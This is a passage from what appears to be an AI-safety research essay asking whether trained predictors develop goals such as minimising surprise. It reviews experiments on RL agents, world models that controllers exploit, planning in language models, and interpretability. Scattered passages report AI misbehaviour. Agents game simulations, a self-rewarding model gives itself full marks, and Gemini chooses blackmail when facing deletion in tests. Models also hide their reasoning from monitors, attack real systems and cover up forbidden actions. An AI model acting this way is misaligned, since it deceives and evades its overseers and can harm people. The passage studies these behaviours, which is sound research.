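Even in the unstable games, some agents found something like the dark room. In Doom, they got themselves killed as soon as possible, because each new game began with a familiar scene. The researchers stopped this by making the character invulnerable. In Tetris, agents could lose quickly by stacking everything in one tower, so the researchers let the episode continue after a loss. The agents' skilful play therefore came partly from their goal and partly from the researchers blocking easier ways to satisfy it.

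Another environment tested whether agents would accept more surprise now for less later. Enemies chase the agent through a building, and a safe room lies behind doors whose positions change every episode. The agent sees unfamiliar things while searching for the doors, but the safe room is very predictable. The trained agent accepted the early surprise. It had needed an extra reward for exploring to discover the room, so the goal of reducing surprise and enough time to benefit weren't sufficient on their own.

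Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, put a similar goal to practical use. They subtract a penalty for unpredictable movement from an agent's normal reward, so that people nearby can more easily anticipate what it will do. On a simulated highway, the strongest penalty reduced the average speed from 5.62 to 5.05 in the simulator's units, and cars stopped overtaking. Slower driving brought less reward per step, but episodes lasted longer, so the total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9. On a roundabout, cars with the penalty instead kept up a high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity and driving fast let them leave it sooner. An engineer who knows that a system prefers predictability may therefore still be unable to predict whether it will speed up or slow down.

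The goal of minimizing surprise helps more with a task when the two coincide closely. In Chen's *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (2020), a small bonus for familiar states improved scores on unseen levels of BossFight, where the player has to avoid lasers. It made little difference on unseen levels of CoinRun, where the player has to find a coin. The agent played poorly when the bonus outweighed the reward for playing well.

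### Networks that predict their own outputs

A predictor can also change what it is scored on without affecting the outside world. In many recent world models, an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a predictor forecasts the list for the next image. This avoids forecasting the irrelevant detail in raw images, but it means the encoder produces the targets as well as the inputs. If the encoder gives the same list for every image, the forecasts are always perfect and the model is useless. Researchers call this representation collapse.

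Suppose a camera in the warehouse sees one parcel and then three. The encoder represents each image as *w* times the number of parcels, and the predictor has so far learned only to expect no change. With *w* = 1, the prediction is 1 and the target is 3, so the squared error is 4. Reducing *w* to 0.9 changes the prediction to 0.9 and the target to 2.7, and the error falls to 3.24. At *w* = 0 the error is zero. With a stop-gradient holding the target at 3, reducing *w* to 0.9 appears to raise the error to 4.41.

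*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) measured how much the stop-gradient matters. Its network, SimSiam, sees two altered versions of the same photograph and uses its encoding of one to predict its encoding of the other. Chen and He then tested how well a simple classifier could identify photographs from the encodings. Accuracy was 67.7% with a stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Without the stop-gradient, the training loss quickly reached its lowest possible value and the outputs stopped varying.

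The stop-gradient alone was not enough. When Chen and He kept it but removed the small predictor network, accuracy was again 0.1%. Their loss uses each version of the photograph once as the input and once as the target, so without a predictor the stop-gradient only halves the size of each update without changing its direction.

In Krueger and colleagues' first test, thousands of learners trained by gradient descent did not adopt a manipulation that would have improved their scores, but in SimSiam gradient descent found one almost immediately. In the first case, the output affected the score through the environment, where no gradient could follow, while in SimSiam it did so through the network itself. Whether ordinary training leads to manipulation seems to depend on which routes from output to score the program happens to leave out of its gradient calculation.

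*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways in which world models of 2026 prevent collapse. Some models take their targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and put a stop-gradient on them. Others keep a pretrained encoder fixed, which prevents collapse but limits what the model can represent. Others add several penalties for uninformative outputs, which can be hard to balance.

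Maes and colleagues' own model, which has 15 million parameters, uses no stop-gradient. It adds one penalty that pushes the encodings towards a bell-curve distribution in every direction. Training can still change the network's targets, but making them constant no longer lowers the total loss, because the penalty grows when the encodings are all alike. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) instead applies the penalty to several randomly chosen parts of the encoding space.

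A model can avoid total collapse and still lose important information. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) shows that standard training can selectively lose the information a controller needs to keep a system stable. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses a similar loss of information about causes and effects. For instance, a warehouse model might represent the shelves in detail but leave out a stack of parcels that is starting to wobble. A planner that relied on this model could knock the stack over, even though the model has no goal of its own.

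### When the policy exploits the predictor

In the reverse failure, the instrumental subsystem exploits errors in the epistemic one. The best-known example is from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained a world model on 10,000 games of Doom played with random actions, then trained a small controller entirely inside the model's simulation. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, while monsters threw fireballs at it.

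In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Nothing like this works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called temperature to adjust how random the simulation was. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game, where a random player survives for 210 steps on average.

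| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

More randomness made the simulation harder to exploit, up to a point. But the controller's exploitation doesn't fully explain the gap at the lowest temperature. At that setting the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from and didn't need to exploit the simulation.

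Only the controller learned to cheat. The world model had learned from old recordings and didn't change while the controller trained. The simulation predicted 2,086 steps, but the real game lasted 193, so anyone who compared forecasts with outcomes would notice the failure. When a world model steers the robot to the quiet aisle, its forecasts match the outcomes, so this check is much less likely to reveal the problem than when a planner exploits its model.

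*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether designers can avoid the problem altogether. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks two policies in the opposite order from how they rank in the real world. The short cut through the glass door is one example. The paper proves that, for any sufficiently large set of policies, a model that doesn't rank them all equally must either rank every pair correctly or be exploitable. The definition counts even tiny reversals, so this result is less serious than it sounds. For designers who can tolerate reversals below a chosen size, the paper derives a planning horizon within which larger ones can't occur.

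Designers can also repair the model where it is weakest. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing people two imagined sequences of events and asking which is more physically realistic. Asking which is *better* could reinforce the model's errors, because people might prefer a sequence in which a robot reaches its goal sooner by passing through a wall. The method concentrates on situations where the model is uncertain. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised a model's accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when situations were chosen at random. A program that knew the correct answers stood in for the people, and the researchers did not measure whether a planner could still exploit the remaining errors.

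### Which of the five conditions the researchers supplied

The experiments differ in how much of Garrabrant's failure the researchers built in.

| System | Search over outputs | Horizon | Influence on what is scored | Awareness of influence | Stable target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues' first test, with population-based training | Only in the outer loop | Only in the outer loop | Yes | No | Low error |
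| Berseth and colleagues' agents | Trial and error over actions | The rest of the episode | Yes | Partial, since the policy sees its model's current settings | Familiar states |
| Chen and He's network without a stop-gradient | Only in training | None | Yes, inside the network | No | Matching outputs |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's world model | No | None | No | No | Low error on recordings |

In every case, people chose the target and the training procedure held it fixed. None of these systems therefore had to keep its own goal as it became more capable, which was the part Garrabrant found hardest to believe.

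Krueger and colleagues' first test comes closest to an unplanned failure, but its learner is little more than two adjustable numbers. Suppose a learner that predicts 0.6 were frozen and the rule then reversed, so that predictions above 0.5 made the first number harder to guess. The learner would keep predicting 0.6 and so fail Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If the outer loop were still running, honest learners would have lower errors and would gradually replace it. The predictor was the result of a selection process that adapted to the consequences of predictions, but it did not adapt to them itself.

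To find out whether a predictor can acquire that adaptation itself, researchers would need one able to represent its own influence. They could train it for accuracy in a setting where its forecasts affect later outcomes, freeze it, and run Kenton and colleagues' test by telling it that the effect of its forecasts had reversed.

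## Evidence from trained language models

The learners in those experiments were too small to represent their own influence. Language models are far larger predictors, and they learn from text about almost everything, including AI systems and the people who use them. If training for accuracy can give a predictor its own goal, a language model is a likely place to find such a goal.

Most language models are pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text, then trained further on example conversations and by reinforcement learning. A goal that appears only after this second stage may have nothing to do with predicting the next token.

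### An optimiser that only fits data

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, found networks that had learned to run their own optimisation. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed a different hidden rule, which the network had to work out from the items it had seen so far.

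Suppose each number is φ times the one before, and the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, 8. The error of a guess at φ is

½[(2 − φ)² + (4 − 2φ)² + (8 − 4φ)²] = 10.5(2 − φ)²

Gradient descent improves the guess in steps. With a step size of 1/42, φ goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, so the forecasts of the next number after each step are 8, 12 and 14. The correct answer is 16.

The trained networks did much the same. A simplified network with one attention layer (the part of a transformer that looks up earlier items) carried out one such step almost exactly. As standard transformers with three or seven layers saw more of a sequence, their errors fell almost exactly like those of an improved version of the method run for three or seven steps, respectively. The networks learned this from ordinary training to predict the next item.

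The procedure resembles fitting a line to points. It adjusts φ to fit numbers the network has already received, and its objective doesn't include the effects of the forecasts. If the forecasts began to influence later numbers, the network would still fit φ the same way. These networks are therefore optimisers, at least if a few steps of gradient descent count as a search, but not agents.

The networks' learned objective could also be slightly wrong for a new task. The researchers gave the networks a list that alternated between questions and answers, where each answer depended only on the question before it. The networks used every item to predict the next one, so they also fitted a rule from each answer to the unrelated question that followed. For a short while, extra examples made their answers worse. This is the same kind of mismatch as learning to seek red things instead of doors, but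 here it only made predictions worse.

### Preparing for later words

A transformer stores the results of its calculations at each token and can look them up at later ones. During pre-training, an error at a later token can therefore change how the model learns to process an earlier one. Because a network has limited capacity, using some of it to prepare for later tokens leaves less for predicting the current one. This is a small exception to the claim in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that training doesn't reward sacrificing one forecast for later ones.

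Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured this sacrifice in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by comparing ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which a stop-gradient keeps errors at later tokens from changing earlier calculations. A myopic model can still use earlier results, but training does not reward it for preparing anything for later tokens.

The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network usually had only to repeat its current input, but with probability *p* it had to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs. Even when *p* was 1%, which gave each sine a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary network learned to calculate the sines in advance. Its scaled error was 0.096. The myopic network's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

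English text gave a very different result. The researchers trained several versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters.

| Version of GPT-2 | Average error per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Predicts only the current token, using an ordinary model's stored results | 3.26 |
| Can't look up anything from earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The third version could use all its capacity on the current token because another model had done the preparation. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability about 2% higher. So the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones. Most of the information that helps with later tokens seems to be a by-product of predicting the current one. Wu and colleagues compare this information to a trail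 of breadcrumbs.

Preparation mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters, but it can matter in tiny models too. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small models on children's stories. The error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic models learned simple grammar about as well as the others, but higher-level information, such as how far into the story a word came, seemed to depend on preparation.

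Rofin and colleagues also examined Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The features that mainly serve later tokens were a worse guide to those tokens than the features that serve the next token. One would expect the reverse if the model were planning, so this again suggests breadcrumbs.

This kind of preparation is quite different from the sacrifice in Garrabrant's story, because the model changes only its own stored results, not the text it has to predict. Pre-training can therefore give a model a horizon longer than one token without giving it any influence over the text it is scored on.

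### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model that writes its own text influences the words that come later. In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that had been through both kinds of training, finishes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced its features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for particular concepts, to check whether it had improvised most of the second line and looked for a rhyme at the end.

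Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line suited to "habit". The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. In another 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, although their tools may have missed some.

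Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning. They say a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to write earlier words that fit it. In their simplest test, models completed the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an".

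One study tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, all of which had some training after pre-training. The smallest model always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. The largest had active features for "accountant", and switching such features off made it less likely to write "an". Strengthening them made "an" more likely in cases where a model had failed, even in the middle-sized models.

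The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. These models seem to carry the rhyme sound forward and find a word for it near the end of the second line.

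A model does not necessarily use a plan that can be read from its internal activity. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, a simple classifier could often identify the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This often changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3 27B, where it worked in up to 63% of attempts. The other models still relied on the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break had almost no effect.

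Weaker signs of planning are common. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) changed many models' rhymes and answers to questions by altering the models' internal activity. How far ahead a model plans depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that predicted text from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path planned further ahead.

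Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training may produce so little planning because the model doesn't have to continue from its own mistakes. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still has "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text does have to continue from its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. Some of Haiku's planning could come from this later training.

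Even planning that came entirely from pre-training wouldn't show that a model had its own goal. Poets choose rhymes in advance, so predicting poems accurately requires anticipating their choices. When the model writes a poem itself, its prediction is self-fulfilling, because predicting a rhyme such as "rabbit" or "habit" leads it to write a line that ends in that word. The experiments give no sign that Haiku favors whichever word makes the rest of the poem easier to predict.

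### Whose goals are they?

On one reading, a pre-trained language model is a simulator with no goals of its own. It infers what kind of text it has been given and continues it in the same way. An accurate continuation of a fraudster's letter will be deceptive, but the aim of deceiving belongs to the fraudster. The same model would continue a police officer's letter just as readily.

The persona reading extends this to models that have had further training. Anthropic's Alignment team has published research on what it calls the persona selection model. The general idea of such accounts is that later training makes the model play one character, a helpful assistant, much more consistently than any other, so the goals users notice are that character's goals.

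Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which the predictor and the character behave differently. They asked Haiku to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual conversation format, and it wrote "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar to the model, but sentences like this usually end with a sport, so guessing one is good prediction. When they asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

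On either reading, the predictor might still have a goal apart from the characters it produces. If so, we might expect that goal to persist when the character changes. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how easily characters can change. Zhong trained a chat model with 2 billion parameters to maximize its own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9. All 60 runs began from the same model but ended with different characters. One claimed to have feelings, another was loyal to a political party, and another gave itself full marks in every answer.

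Zhong calls this a toy project, and it didn't check whether all 60 characters shared a goal. But it shows that reinforcement can produce very different apparent goals from one starting model. Seeing a goal in a model after reinforcement is therefore weak evidence that the original predictor had it.

Asking a model about its goals may not reveal them. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that the part of a current AI system that talks to users doesn't control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely reassured the Soviet government because nobody had told him that Germany was preparing to invade.

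Yudkowsky bases this on his own observation of models from August 2026, but Lindsey and colleagues had already found a harmless case of the same separation. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the total is near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to explain addition in different ways, so its explanation didn't describe its own calculation. A model's account of its goals could be wrong for the same reason.

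### Predictions that are also actions

On a third reading, a simulator might have goals once its outputs have consequences. When a language model controls a computer, its next token may send an email or delete a file, so its prediction of what it will do also causes the action. Supporters of this reading describe such a model as a self-predictor, whose predictions and outputs form a loop with the world.

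One proposal defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. If a person's belief that they will pick up a glass of water reliably leads them to pick it up, the belief is an action. The proposal defines a goal as something the predictor expects to happen that also depends on its actions. Being hydrated would be a goal, but the sunrise would not, because the sun will rise whatever the person does. This definition of a goal is incomplete, because people also have goals they think they probably won't achieve, such as winning an Olympic medal.

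This closely resembles Demski's FixDT, except that FixDT's agent picks the self-fulfilling belief with the best consequences, while a self-predictor settles on the most coherent continuation of its situation. Unlike Garrabrant's subsystem, neither tries to make the world easier to predict.

Supporters cite tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Gemini often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically more often when it described the scenario as a puzzle or simulation, and less often when it described it as a trap. On the self-predictor reading, Gemini worked out what kind of story it was in and continued it. For example, if an AI system in a story is about to be deleted and has blackmail material, blackmail is the obvious next event.

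There are other explanations. A system with stable goals about the real world would have no reason to behave well in a world it thought was imaginary, just as a kind person may attack without mercy in a board game. Or reinforcement learning on puzzle-like tasks may have taught Gemini to look for the move that a puzzle seems to require. Its written reasoning also may not have caused its choices, in which case sorting the scenarios by that reasoning would reveal little about why it acted.

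An experiment could distinguish some of these explanations by changing what Gemini is told will follow from its answer while keeping the story as similar as possible. If Gemini stopped choosing blackmail when told that a real person would receive the message, its choice would depend on the consequences. If only changes to the story's style made a difference, the self-predictor reading would be more plausible. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency also changes the consequences.

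### What happens if the loop closes

In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the researcher Jan Kulveit compares language models with active inference, the theory by Friston and others that animals perceive and act to reduce prediction error. He describes pre-training as a strange edge case of this process, because the model receives inputs but can't act on their source. Once people use the model, its outputs do affect the world, but it learns from these effects slowly or not at all, whereas a person who moves a hand sees it move immediately.

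Kulveit thinks that an active-inference system without built-in preferences would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the expectations that keep animals from staying in the dark room. If its loop closed as an animal's does, it might therefore come close to having the goal that Garrabrant described.

A model's outputs could influence later training data in several ways, which carry different risks. People already post model-written text online, where developers may collect it to train later models. Pre-training treats that text as fixed data to predict. Results on repeated retraining suggest that this process would push models towards self-confirming forecasts, but would not reward any model for making the world predictable.

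In a much faster loop, within a single conversation, the model writes something, reads the reply, and adjusts to it without any change to its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks also adjusted to their sequences without weight changes, by fitting a rule to what had already appeared. So the ability to learn from replies doesn't by itself lead a model to choose its words to get particular replies.

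Reinforcement learning is the training method that most directly rewards a model for the consequences of its outputs. The reward is usually for pleasing users or completing tasks, so any goal a model acquires this way is more likely to concern approval or success than accuracy. A developer who rewarded a model for forecasting events that its own forecasts could influence would create the incentive that Krueger and colleagues built into their tests.

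### Has a language model traded accuracy for predictability?

Nobody appears to have observed a language model deliberately making a worse prediction to make later data easier to predict. To see what researchers would have to look for, suppose that at some point in human-written stories, the next word is "sun" 60% of the time and "rain" 40% of the time. Stories about rain are more formulaic, so the total prediction error over their next ten words is 5 lower than for stories about sun.

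If the true chance of "rain" as the next word were 40%, a model that gave it 90% would have an average error of 1.42 on that word, compared with 0.67 for a model that gave it 40%. In pre-training, this extra 0.75 would not reduce the error on later words, because somebody has already written the rest of the story. Further training should therefore correct the distortion. But if the model kept the distortion and then wrote its own stories, it would write "rain" 90% of the time instead of 40%, and its average error over the next ten words would fall by 2.5.

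Researchers could check whether a model favors words that lead to predictable text by comparing its probabilities with how often people use each word. An excess of such words would be suspicious, but it could have another cause. A model that always writes its most probable next word can get stuck repeating a phrase, and repeated text is very easy to predict. The model gives up no accuracy by doing this, because each repeated word is still its best guess. The researchers would also have to show that the excess disappears when those words no longer make later text predictable.

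The closest measured sacrifice is the 0.02 that GPT-2 gives up to prepare for later tokens. This preparation improves its predictions of those tokens but doesn't change the tokens themselves. Pre-training doesn't reward a model for changing them, and, as expected, no one has observed a model doing so. This gives little reassurance about models that learn from the effects of their own outputs.

### How well researchers understand these models

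In March 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* stated that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Researchers have since improved their tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which is intended to be easier to interpret than the output of earlier tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from a method that more reliably identifies the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

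Leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team did so first, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team followed, and Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better than fully explaining its mechanisms, which has proved hard. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

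One reason for the change is that reading what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

By Garrabrant's standard, researchers still don't understand nearly enough to run into his version of the failure. They can trace how a model arrives at one rhyme, but they can't give a model the goal of accuracy and confirm that the model will keep that goal. Companies have nevertheless built very capable systems, and some have misbehaved. Lindsey mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. These cases fit Garrabrant's expectation that a system would go wrong in some other way, since they don't seem to have been aimed at making the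 world easier to predict.

The same lack of understanding makes it hard to rule out that training produced an accuracy-seeking part by luck. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for a planned word are apparently the same ones that are active when the word appears in a text. Likewise, finding a representation of accuracy inside a predictor wouldn't establish that the predictor seeks accuracy, because a model may represent accuracy just to follow a conversation about it. Researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the model's choices changed. They have done this for rhymes and for "a" and "an", where they knew which word to look for. A hidden goal might not produce any one identifiable word, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest working backwards from broader behaviour, such as a refusal or a particular piece of advice.
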